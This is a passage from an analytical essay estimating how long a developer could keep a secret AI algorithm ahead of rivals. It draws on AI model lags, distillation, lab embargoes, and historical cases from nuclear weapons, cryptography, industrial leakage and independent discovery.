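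A lead can also be missing from public scores. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* on 4 December that Anthropic had disclosed an internal model that scored 186.3 on a related scale, on which Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. If points on the two scales are worth about the same, the internal model is six months ahead of the public one at 14 points a year, or three months ahead at the faster pace. OpenAI and Google presumably have unreleased models too, so nobody outside these companies knows how their best models rank.

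### How soon did rivals match Mythos?

Claude Mythos Preview is closer to the case of a developer keeping a powerful system to itself. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack software. Rivals knew the model existed, but most couldn't use it.

Anthropic and OpenAI were already close in general ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with extra safeguards. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and Fable 5 scores 162.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Fable 5 is an imperfect stand-in for Mythos Preview because its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, which may lower its score.

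The lead lasted longer in hacking. In June, Epoch reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. A rival that followed the trend would have caught up around November. OpenAI caught up somewhat earlier. At the beginning of September, Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cyber line* that Astra, then unreleased, could find flaws in real software and chain them into attacks without help. OpenAI called it the first AI to do so and restricted the strongest version to chosen partners, much as Anthropic had done.

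That suggests about five months, though nobody has published a direct comparison of Astra and Mythos Preview on the same tests. By mid-October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, roughly March or April, on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome but broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

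So a model that Anthropic kept from the public, and that most competitors had no chance to copy, seems to have given it a lead of about five months in one important skill and almost none overall. But Anthropic had announced the result and given access to dozens of outside people who could talk about it. A team that told nobody would be in a stronger position.

### Matching a system without knowing how it works

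These lags can be longer or shorter than the secrecy period. They are longer when a follower has the insight but can't afford to use it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if such companies learned a new method on the day of a release, they would still need to start a training run that might take three months, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

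Developers trying to copy a method also have to find out which of the things they hear are true. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if copied knowledge had made the experiments unnecessary. But a small group of academics got close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, so a shortage of chips doesn't always keep others far behind.

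If a follower matches the leader's results without learning the insight behind them, the lag is shorter than the secrecy period. The usual way is distillation, in which a company asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company's model picks up much of the stronger model's behaviour, but the company may learn nothing about the methods that produced it.

According to Epoch, about four billion tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one) were enough to distill much of R1's reasoning ability into other models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so a very small student loses much of the teacher's skill. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed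 for training severalfold across a broad range of skills, which narrows a tenfold gap in computing power but doesn't close it. The student also has to practice by trial and error to become good at long tasks.

People dispute how much of China's progress this explains. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (July 2026) noted that American AI companies wanted the government to regulate it. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. According to Reuters, in talks that summer Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique.

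Reuters also found disagreement about distillation's effect. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason the Chinese companies had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with those companies called it one factor among several. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Sequoia Capital credits the Chinese laboratories with world-class researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own, and thinks distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a good model into one near the frontier.

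Most people with an opinion on this have an interest in it. American companies would gain from restrictions on their competitors, and Chinese ones don't want to look like copyists. The length of the lag doesn't show who is right, because a follower who distils and a follower who works everything out with too few chips could both end up six months behind. But the Sequoia account fits the evidence better than the official's, because DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models when only OpenAI and perhaps Google had one, and it couldn't have learned that method from distillation alone.

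Copying the skills of an efficient general learner would be very different from copying its learning method. Suppose the method's holder sold access to a system that had taught itself accountancy. A rival could train a language model on the system's answers until it was good at accountancy, but that model still couldn't learn another trade in an afternoon. The holder would lose much of its commercial edge but keep its method secret. If it sold nothing, rivals would have no answers to copy.

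The open and Chinese models trail by six or seven months partly because of a shortage of chips. Such a shortage would hardly slow a rival if the algorithm needs as little computing power to train as Byrnes expects.

### What companies do to keep a secret for six months

The steps companies take to protect a secret also show how long they think it is worth keeping. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication. Researchers also had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer papers for general use today.

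In the same month Business Insider reported that some of DeepMind's staff in Britain had agreements not to work for a competitor after they left. These lasted six months for some people who worked on Gemini and up to a year for some senior researchers, who were still paid their salaries during that time. California makes most such agreements unenforceable, so the American laboratories can't easily do the same with staff there.

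A company that pays a researcher not to work for a year must believe that much of what the researcher knows will still be valuable for a good part of that year. It doesn't have to expect any particular method to stay secret that long, because the leave also delays a competitor's access to the researcher's skill and judgement. DeepMind may also simply have copied a familiar contract, since long periods of paid leave before changing employers are common in British finance.

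The embargo is better evidence, because it applies to specific results. If DeepMind expected rivals to find a method within a few weeks, six months of silence would gain it little and would annoy researchers who want credit for their work. If it expected the method to stay valuable for years, it wouldn't plan to publish after six months. Six months is also close to the lags that Epoch measures, although DeepMind may have chosen it as much to suit product launches and paper review times as because of any estimate of how soon others would catch up.

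An embargo like that covers hundreds of ordinary improvements. If the company found a learning algorithm that made its data centres unnecessary, it would surely treat it differently, and might never publish it. So the six months reflect roughly how long DeepMind thinks a typical good idea gives it an advantage, and it would probably try to protect an exceptional one for longer.

### Forecasts of how long secrets last

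Few people have predicted how long a lead in AI would last. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about dangerous AI, argued that nobody could solve the problem just by declining to build such a system. He wrote that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, in part because researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms and because the chips are everywhere.

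No one can test that forecast directly yet, but the spread of ordinary models gives a rough comparison. Five other companies had passed GPT-4's score within 18 months, and eight within two years. Five passed o1-preview's score in less than eight months. Yudkowsky's two years look slow by that standard, even though OpenAI kept the details of both models secret. The comparison would not hold if the leader used its advantage to stop the others, which nobody tried to do with GPT-4.

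In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected that, without far better security, American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs behind general intelligence to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He thought these secrets mattered more at the time than the weights of existing models, because later systems would be built on the breakthroughs.

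The longer of Aschenbrenner's two deadlines passed in June 2026. Since then Chinese companies have stayed several months behind on most measures, and the American government has publicly accused them mainly of training on the outputs of American models. We might expect a smaller gap if Chinese laboratories had received every important method as it was discovered. But they have fewer chips, so they could have had all the methods and still trailed by that much, and no one would announce a successful theft. The public evidence therefore only slightly favors the view that he was wrong.

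He did overestimate how much the leak might matter. Seven months after he wrote, DeepSeek reproduced the biggest algorithmic advance of the period and then published it. Whether or not a spy was involved, tighter lab security would probably have extended OpenAI's lead by months rather than years.

Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027* implies the shortest secrecy period of all. In it, five of the thousand people who know a company's methods are informants for a rival state. If one of them understands a new method, the state can have it within weeks. Other companies would learn nothing from this, so a secret might last three weeks against the state and a year against them. The scores can't confirm this either, but they do show that if a state has such access, it hasn't yet used it to build a system as good as the best American one.

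In 2022, Cottier cautiously predicted that groups favouring openness would keep reproducing and releasing what closed laboratories built for at least five years. His forecast has held up fairly well. Four years later these groups still do so, although Meta, which released OPT-175B, has moved towards keeping its best models closed. Cottier thought the practice would probably weaken considerably after those five years, either because the leaders had got too far ahead to copy or because the followers had decided their models were too dangerous to release.

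## How long have other technical secrets lasted?

AI companies have kept their methods secret for only a few years, and most of those methods were modest improvements on what everyone already had. A few discoveries in other fields mattered much more, and they are old enough that historians know roughly when rivals got them.

### The atomic bomb

Some physicists tried to keep research relevant to an atomic bomb secret before anyone was building one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938 and published within weeks. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a chain reaction might make a weapon possible, and in February 1939 he began asking colleagues abroad to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, from which other physicists could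 see that a chain reaction was likely. After that, physicists in the United States saw little point in withholding their own results.

The next attempt worked better. In June 1940 two Americans announced the discovery of neptunium, the element just before plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them, and a committee decided which to hold back. The journals recorded when each paper arrived and printed many of them after the war, so physicists still got credit for their work, which probably helped the agreement hold.

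Szilard also got Enrico Fermi to withhold his finding that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it wouldn't work, so the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence mattered, because another German physicist suspected the impurities and the army thought purer graphite would cost too much. Still, a rival that knows what it wants to build may lose years because it lacks one measurement.

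The lack of published fission research was itself a clue that the work had become secret. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause. Early in 1942 he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American fission researchers had stopped appearing in the journals. Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

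Nobody knows how much Flerov's letter achieved. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in autumn 1941, and Stalin's government approved a small programme in September 1942. Flerov could tell only that a project existed, not how to build a bomb. Someone like him would find it harder to notice silence from an AI laboratory that already publishes little than from a university group that suddenly stopped publishing.

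Spies gave the Soviet Union the key idea for the plutonium bomb, implosion, which means squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives placed all around it. Seth Neddermeyer proposed it at the Los Alamos laboratory in April 1943. By March 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, was writing assessments of it. In June the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb, about six weeks before the Americans tested it on 16 July 1945.

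The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the United States, even though its bomb was a close copy of the American design. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, cites this gap to argue that an AI project could keep a long lead even if some spies infiltrated it.

Most of the delay came from having to make the plutonium. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested its bomb 32 months later. The same step had taken the Americans 31 months, so a detailed description of the bomb saved Soviet engineers no time there. But the historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without the spies they would have succeeded by 1951 or 1952, rather than in 1949.

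American officials disagreed about how long their lead in atomic weapons would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and was in charge of keeping it secret, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up, partly because he believed it had no good uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who advised the government on science, wrote in September 1944 that any country with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union took about four years, which was within Bush and Conant's estimate and a fifth of Groves's.

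A rival copying a learning algorithm wouldn't have to wait for a material like plutonium. Kokotajlo's other example, recalled from memory, is Britain's attempt to keep its early industrial technology at home, which failed because people smuggled out designs and expertise. The best known, Samuel Slater, had worked in an English cotton mill. He sailed to New York in 1789, having memorized the machines' design, despite a ban on skilled textile workers leaving, and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

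### Two secrets about ciphers

Cryptography is a better comparison because a new method of making or breaking ciphers can fit on a few pages, and anyone who understands it can use it with an ordinary computer.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that in principle they didn't have to. The receiver could hand out one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them, but Ellis couldn't find any mathematics that would do this.

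Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ about two months earlier, heard about the problem in November 1973 and solved it in a single evening. In his method, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the product, N. The sender turns a message m, written as a number, into the coded message

c = m^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Reversing this is easy for someone who knows the two primes, but as far as anyone knows it is impractical for everyone else. Early the next year, Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others can hear.

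Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published Ellis's idea and Williamson's method in November 1976. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found RSA, a slightly more general version of Cocks's cipher. None of them knew about the British work, which GCHQ did not reveal until December 1997.

GCHQ kept its papers secret for 24 years, but it had Cocks's method to itself for only three years and five months. It gained very little in that time, because the arithmetic was slow on the machines of the day and the agency didn't use the method widely. When Diffie tracked Ellis down in 1982, Ellis told him that the Americans had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

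IBM's secret lasted far longer. In 1974, its researchers worked out a new attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's cipher for unclassified data. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the outputs. In a weak cipher, some differences between the outputs appear much more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

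IBM adjusted the substitution tables of the Data Encryption Standard to resist differential cryptanalysis, but kept the reason quiet at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which seems to have known the technique already. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the technique to other academics in August 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that his team had known it for twenty years.

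The tables were public all that time. Academics studied them for 15 years, and many suspected that the unexplained numbers hid a back door. Once Biham and Shamir had the technique, they could see that DES resisted it unusually well and that small changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker. Outsiders had not been able to work backwards from the finished design to the idea behind it, which is some evidence that a company could sell a product without revealing how it works.

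IBM's secret lasted 16 years and the other less than four, probably because more people wanted a way to share keys than a way to break ciphers like DES. Diffie had spent years travelling around the United States looking for a key-sharing method, and computer networks were making the problem urgent. Hardly anyone outside government worked on breaking ciphers like DES until the 1980s. IBM was also ahead only of the public, and apparently had no lead over the NSA.

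### Keeping a secret and keeping a lead

Splitting each lead into its two parts makes these cases look quite different. The rivals are the Soviet Union for implosion and academic researchers for the ciphers.

| Insight | Secrecy period | Catch-up time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implosion (April 1943) | 23 months | 53 months | 76 months |
| Cocks's cipher (November 1973) | 41 months | Days | 41 months |
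| Differential cryptanalysis (1974) | About 16 years | Weeks at most | About 16 years |

The United States spent 27 of its 76 months building its own bomb, which leaves a lead of 49 months between the two tests. It kept the secret for less time than either GCHQ or IBM did. Most of its lead came from factories, which Byrnes's few-chip learning algorithm would not need. If he is right about the hardware, a lead in such an algorithm would be more like the leads in the cipher cases, which ended almost as soon as the secrets got out.

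I would be wrong to read 41 months or 16 years as a forecast, though.

GCHQ's mathematicians worked under the Official Secrets Act and had no competitors offering them jobs. The open research community in cryptography was tiny. AI has thousands of researchers who often change employers, and its companies spend billions looking for better methods.

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a table of six strategic technology races, which he uses to judge whether a leader could finish its takeoff before the runner-up began. Dating each race by the two countries' first successes gives these lags:

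| Technology | Leader | Runner-up | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile (long-range test) | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 |
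| Missile with several independently aimed warheads (in service) | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 60 |

The median lead is 12 months, but it depends on what counts as a success. The Soviet fusion device of 1953 was a more limited design than the American one, and a real counterpart came only in November 1955, after 37 months. The first American in space made a suborbital flight, and the first American to orbit the Earth did so ten months after Yuri Gagarin. Using these later milestones raises the median to 26 months.

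Secrecy explains only part of these lags. In most of the races, both countries were already working towards the same goal, and the runner-up would have finished soon afterwards even if it had learned nothing from the leader. The lags in space were short, as one would expect with two well-funded programmes running side by side. Two AI companies that had both committed to the same new approach might finish just as close together.

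### How fast industrial technology leaks

Bombs and ciphers are unusual secrets, and companies routinely lose ordinary ones. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield reported on 100 American firms in thirteen manufacturing industries. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

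A rival that knows how something works still needs time to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study of 48 new products in which imitators took on average 70% as long as the innovator to get from the start of research to the first sale. For about half the products, the figure was below 40% or above 100%. Imitation cost at least as much as the original work for about one product in seven, often because the innovator had know-how that rivals couldn't easily get.

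For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 research managers how long a competitor in their industry would need to duplicate a major new process that had no patent. The typical answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries, and less than a year in 22. The managers usually thought that only three to five firms could duplicate it at all.

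An algorithm that its holder never sells is more like a manufacturing process than a product, because rivals can't buy it and take it apart. The managers considered secrecy more useful for processes than for products. In the largest group of industries, they rated it 4.6 out of 7 for protecting a process and 3.5 for a product. But they rated being first higher, at 5.4 for a process and 5.6 for a product. They also thought a rival's own research was a better way to learn about a new process than hiring the innovator's staff.

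The internet does not seem to have made leaks much faster. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, put similar questions to firms in Flanders in 2014. Among those that gave a time, important research decisions took an average of 14.9 months to reach competitors, within the range Mansfield had found three decades earlier. Imitations appeared an average of 19 months after the product went on sale. Only about a hundred firms could answer, and people who tested the survey beforehand found the timing questions difficult.

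Knowledge can take longer to become useful than to leak. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long companies took to cite each other's work, and found that the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 for technology. A citation appears only after someone has used the idea and written about it, so these lags are closer to the length of a lead than to the time the knowledge stayed secret.

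### A 26-year-old puzzle

An old secret that came out in October 2026 suggests that such averages may be getting out of date. Much of the web's security relies on elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign and encrypt data. The American standards agency adopted a set of them in 2000. Each came from a "seed", a long number that the NSA had supplied without explaining its origin, and some people suspected a back door.

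Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best explanation anyone had for where the seeds came from. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, was said to have made them by scrambling a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", which he later forgot. People spent years trying to guess the sentence, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it.

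An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Claude solved it in under half an hour. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer by writing his own program. Someone had generated the seeds with a standard random number generator started with the clock time. The seed for the most widely used curve dates from 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997.

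Once someone thinks to try clock times, an ordinary computer can test all of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 in less than a day. People could have done this at any time since 2000, but they believed the story about the sentence. About half the seeds the method produces never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda couldn't find out why.

This is weak evidence about well-guarded secrets. The NSA seems to have lost track of the answer rather than protected it, and anyone could check a guess immediately against the published numbers. A rival looking for a learning algorithm has no such numbers and has to train a system to find out whether an idea works. But AI can try many ideas that people have neglected, with little effort for each, which would help with both kinds of search.

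The kind of secret IBM kept also looks less safe now. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES, even though experts had studied AES for more than two decades. If a company found something like differential cryptanalysis today, it would be surprising if outsiders again took 16 years to discover it.

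### The secrets nobody knows about

We know about GCHQ's and IBM's discoveries because the people who made them disclosed them after outsiders had found the same things. Like the lists of copied AI models, these cases leave out the secrets that people are still keeping, so they make secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

The Flemish survey gives some idea of how large this effect could be. Of 423 firms, 65% said that important research decisions had leaked, and the average of 14.9 months leaves out the other 35%. Suppose those firms had each kept their secret for five years so far. With a constant rate of leaks, the estimate is the number of leaks divided by the total time during which a secret could have leaked:

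0.65 ÷ (0.65 × 1.24 + 0.35 × 5) ≈ 0.25 a year

That gives a mean of about four years instead of 15 months. The five-year figure is an assumption, and some of the 35% had probably lost their secrets without noticing, which would bring the estimate back down.

As a guide to AI, the nuclear race has the opposite problem of making leads look too long. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale points out that a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Governments can watch mines and reactors, and they can buy up ore, as the United States and Britain did during the Second World War. Little of this would work against an AI project that needed only ten chips.

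A compact secret that needed no rare materials has lasted more than a century. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and midwives in London, invented the obstetric forceps around 1600. They are said to have carried the instrument into the room in a closed box and blindfolded the mother. The first published description appeared in the 1730s. Only a few relatives knew the design at any time, they made a good living from it, and their competitors had no journals or research budgets to help them look for it.

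## Would others find the algorithm by themselves?

Other people are already looking for efficient general learning, and no security measure can stop one of them from having the same idea as whoever discovers it first. This will make the secret harder to keep than the Chamberlens' was, because their competitors had no research programmes for finding out what was in the box.

### When two people find the same thing

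In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their paper. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* notes that in most cases the discoveries came within the same decade.

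Robert Merton, another sociologist, was more careful about the word "inevitable", arguing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that it applies only when the necessary knowledge exists and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Nobody knows how many are enough, and historians usually don't record the people who worked on the same problem and failed.

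A list like Ogburn and Thomas's also makes the gap between first and second discoverer look too short. Once somebody publishes, most others stop looking, so a second discovery that would have come 30 years later never happens. Unpublished work is a better guide to how long a secret might last. Henry Cavendish, a reclusive English scientist, left many of his results in his private papers, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that other people later rediscovered them. In 1772 he showed that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, 13 years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law. In 1781 he found the relation between voltage and current that Georg Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827. Others rediscovered GCHQ's cipher in less than four years, but far more people were working on codes in the 1970s than on electricity in the 1770s.

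Important inventions often have more than one inventor. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 to see whether other people had the same idea. For 105 of them, someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72, or 38%, someone else succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. But independence is hard to establish so long afterwards, and an inventor who had heard a rumour of someone else's work had little reason to admit it.

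The rate for ordinary research is much lower. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several attempts to measure it in *How common is independent discovery?* In 1966, 1.2% of 1,947 scientists said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project, which suggests about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, two teams had worked on the same thing for 2.9% of proteins. If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67%. Clancy thinks important ideas attract more people and supposes a rate of 10% a year for them, which would cut the chance to 12%.

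Even if the chance of rediscovery were 10% a year, a secret would have a 50% chance of lasting six and a half years. That is far longer than any lag between AI models so far, so it matters a lot which kind of idea this is. According to Clancy, the ideas most likely to go a long time without being rediscovered are those whose importance is clear only afterwards. General intelligence is widely seen as valuable, and thousands of people are trying to build it, but the decisive step might look like a dull question about how one layer of the cortex is wired, which only a few people are studying.

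Research communities that don't talk to each other can also develop in different directions. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematics diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on similar problems.

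### Does a long delay mean a long lead?

If researchers have failed to find the algorithm for decades, one might expect them to need decades more after the first discovery. Suppose they have searched at a steady pace for T years before someone finds it, and that at the start every order of magnitude of difficulty seemed equally likely. The chance that nobody else finds it in the next t years is then

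T / (T + t)

After 40 years of searching, there is a 1 in 41 chance of a second discovery within a year and an even chance that it takes more than another 40 years.

But far more people, money and computing power go into AI now than in the 1980s, so it makes more sense to measure the search by work done than by years. On the same assumptions, the second discovery has an even chance of arriving by the time the field's total work is double what it was at the first. If the amount of work per year keeps doubling at regular intervals, that takes one interval.

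| Search effort | Chance of a second discovery within a year | Even chance of a second discovery after |
|---|---|---|
| Steady for 40 years | 2% | 40 years |
| Doubling every 10 years | 7% | 10 years |
| Doubling every 3 years | 21% | 3 years |
| Doubling every year | 50% | 1 year |
| Doubling every 6 months | 75% | 6 months |

The earlier model of how secrets get out used a made-up rate of 0.5 a year for independent discovery, which corresponds to effort that doubles about every 17 months. The number of people working on brain-like learning may be growing more slowly than that, but effort could easily grow faster if AI does much of the searching.

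The formula also assumes that the algorithm could have been found all along. If it depends on something new, such as a better map of the brain's wiring, the earlier decades of failure are almost no guide to how long the next person will take. Someone will probably find it soon after the missing piece appears, and others with the same piece will find it soon after that. The holder can best judge whether this applies. If its work relied on a dataset published last spring, it should expect others to find the algorithm soon. It can reasonably hope for a longer lead if someone could have had the idea in 1995.

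Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the delay: if such a valuable algorithm existed, somebody would already have found it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls this a typical argument of Paul Christiano's. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly many years after becoming possible, but gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Simple ideas can also take a long time to find. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant way to handle it.

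Byrnes's best-known example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody had proved it, even though a proof would have earned a million dollars and lasting fame. "I guess it's hard", he wrote. His main reply, though, is that nobody has worked out the algorithm that the cortex already runs, despite decades of effort and billions of dollars.

Anyone who accepts this reply should expect the secret to last longer. If the algorithm exists, a great many clever people have missed it, and most of the people who might find it a second time are those same people. The objection is a stronger argument against the algorithm existing at all than against its discoverer being able to keep a lead.

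### Knowing that it can be done

A demonstration gives others more reason to keep searching, even if it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a funder thinks an approach has a 10% chance of working and that, if it does work, a team has a 30% chance of success each year. The chance of success this year is then 3%. After three years of failure, the funder's confidence in the approach has dropped below 4%, and the project probably ends. If a rival then shows that the approach works, the chance of success in the coming year rises to 30%, and another year of failure is no longer a good reason to give up.

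AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes that proteins fold into, is the best-documented recent case. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests such programs on protein shapes that have not yet been made public. On 30 November 2020, the organisers announced that AlphaFold 2 had been remarkably accurate. DeepMind published its full method on 15 July 2021.

By then David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which entered a continuous public test on 15 May, five and a half months after the announcement. The group released a draft paper in June. The final version, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), came out on the same day as DeepMind's paper. UW Medicine said in *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that the group had "largely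 recreated the performance" of DeepMind's program.

RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2, though it clearly beat the other leading programs on the contest's proteins, including the group's own entry. Baek and colleagues thought limited hardware might explain part of the gap, because it restricted the size of the models they could try. DeepMind had also reported using several chips for days on individual predictions. One version of RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on a single gaming graphics card, after a search of about an hour and a half for related proteins.

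Baker's group knew much more than that the problem was solvable, because DeepMind had outlined five main features of its design at the contest's conference. These included passing information back and forth between a protein's sequence and a map of the distances between its parts. Baek and colleagues tried different combinations of the features, then added a third track that worked on the three-dimensional shape at the same time. Baker's group had also come second in the contest, so few others could have caught up as quickly. Seven months is therefore a rough guide to how long a very strong rival needs when it has seen the result and heard an outline of the method. A rival that had heard no outline would probably have taken longer.

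RoseTTAFold's design also differed from AlphaFold 2's, so a rival may match most of a system's performance without finding the same insight. A developer who thinks its secret is the only way to get those results may therefore overestimate how long its lead will last.

Everyone already has evidence that efficient general learning is possible, because people do it. Unlike the brain, a working machine would also show that someone can write the algorithm down in the next few years and that today's chips can run it. Whoever has the algorithm therefore has a strong reason not to demonstrate it to anyone, even friendly investors.

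### What AI does to the search

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The theorem is that some easily defined families of polynomials can't be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed the question in 1979. Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, published by China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the releases came about four hours apart and that the proofs share some ideas but differ in key steps. The differences suggest that neither company simply copied the other.

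If a proof had been equally likely to turn up on any day, the chance of a second proof within a day of one that took 47 years would be about 1 in 17,000. The release dates may exaggerate the coincidence, because a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it quickly when a competitor publishes. But even if the proofs were two months apart, the chance would be only about 1 in 280. The long delay was a poor guide to how soon a second proof would come, because the searchers had changed. Two companies now had AI systems that could do what nobody had managed since 1979, and both used them on the same well-known problem.

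AI also helped solve the Riemann hypothesis that month. In August, the website that carried Zhang's report had run a headline saying that Anthropic's attempt had failed. Byrnes had imagined a critic saying that the hypothesis would surely be solved if companies spent billions on it, as they were doing on AI. He answered "Maybe! But not necessarily." The money that companies spent on AI helped solve it the year after he wrote. He was right that a great prize can go unclaimed for a very long time, but the time it has already gone unclaimed is now much weaker evidence of how long it will stay that way.

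It also weakens his view that language models will only be useful tools in the search for the algorithm. He adds that he is not sure he would care if they did find it, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But anyone keeping the algorithm secret would have to care, because if one company's AI finds it, another company with a similar model, trained on much the same papers, may only need to ask its own model the same question.

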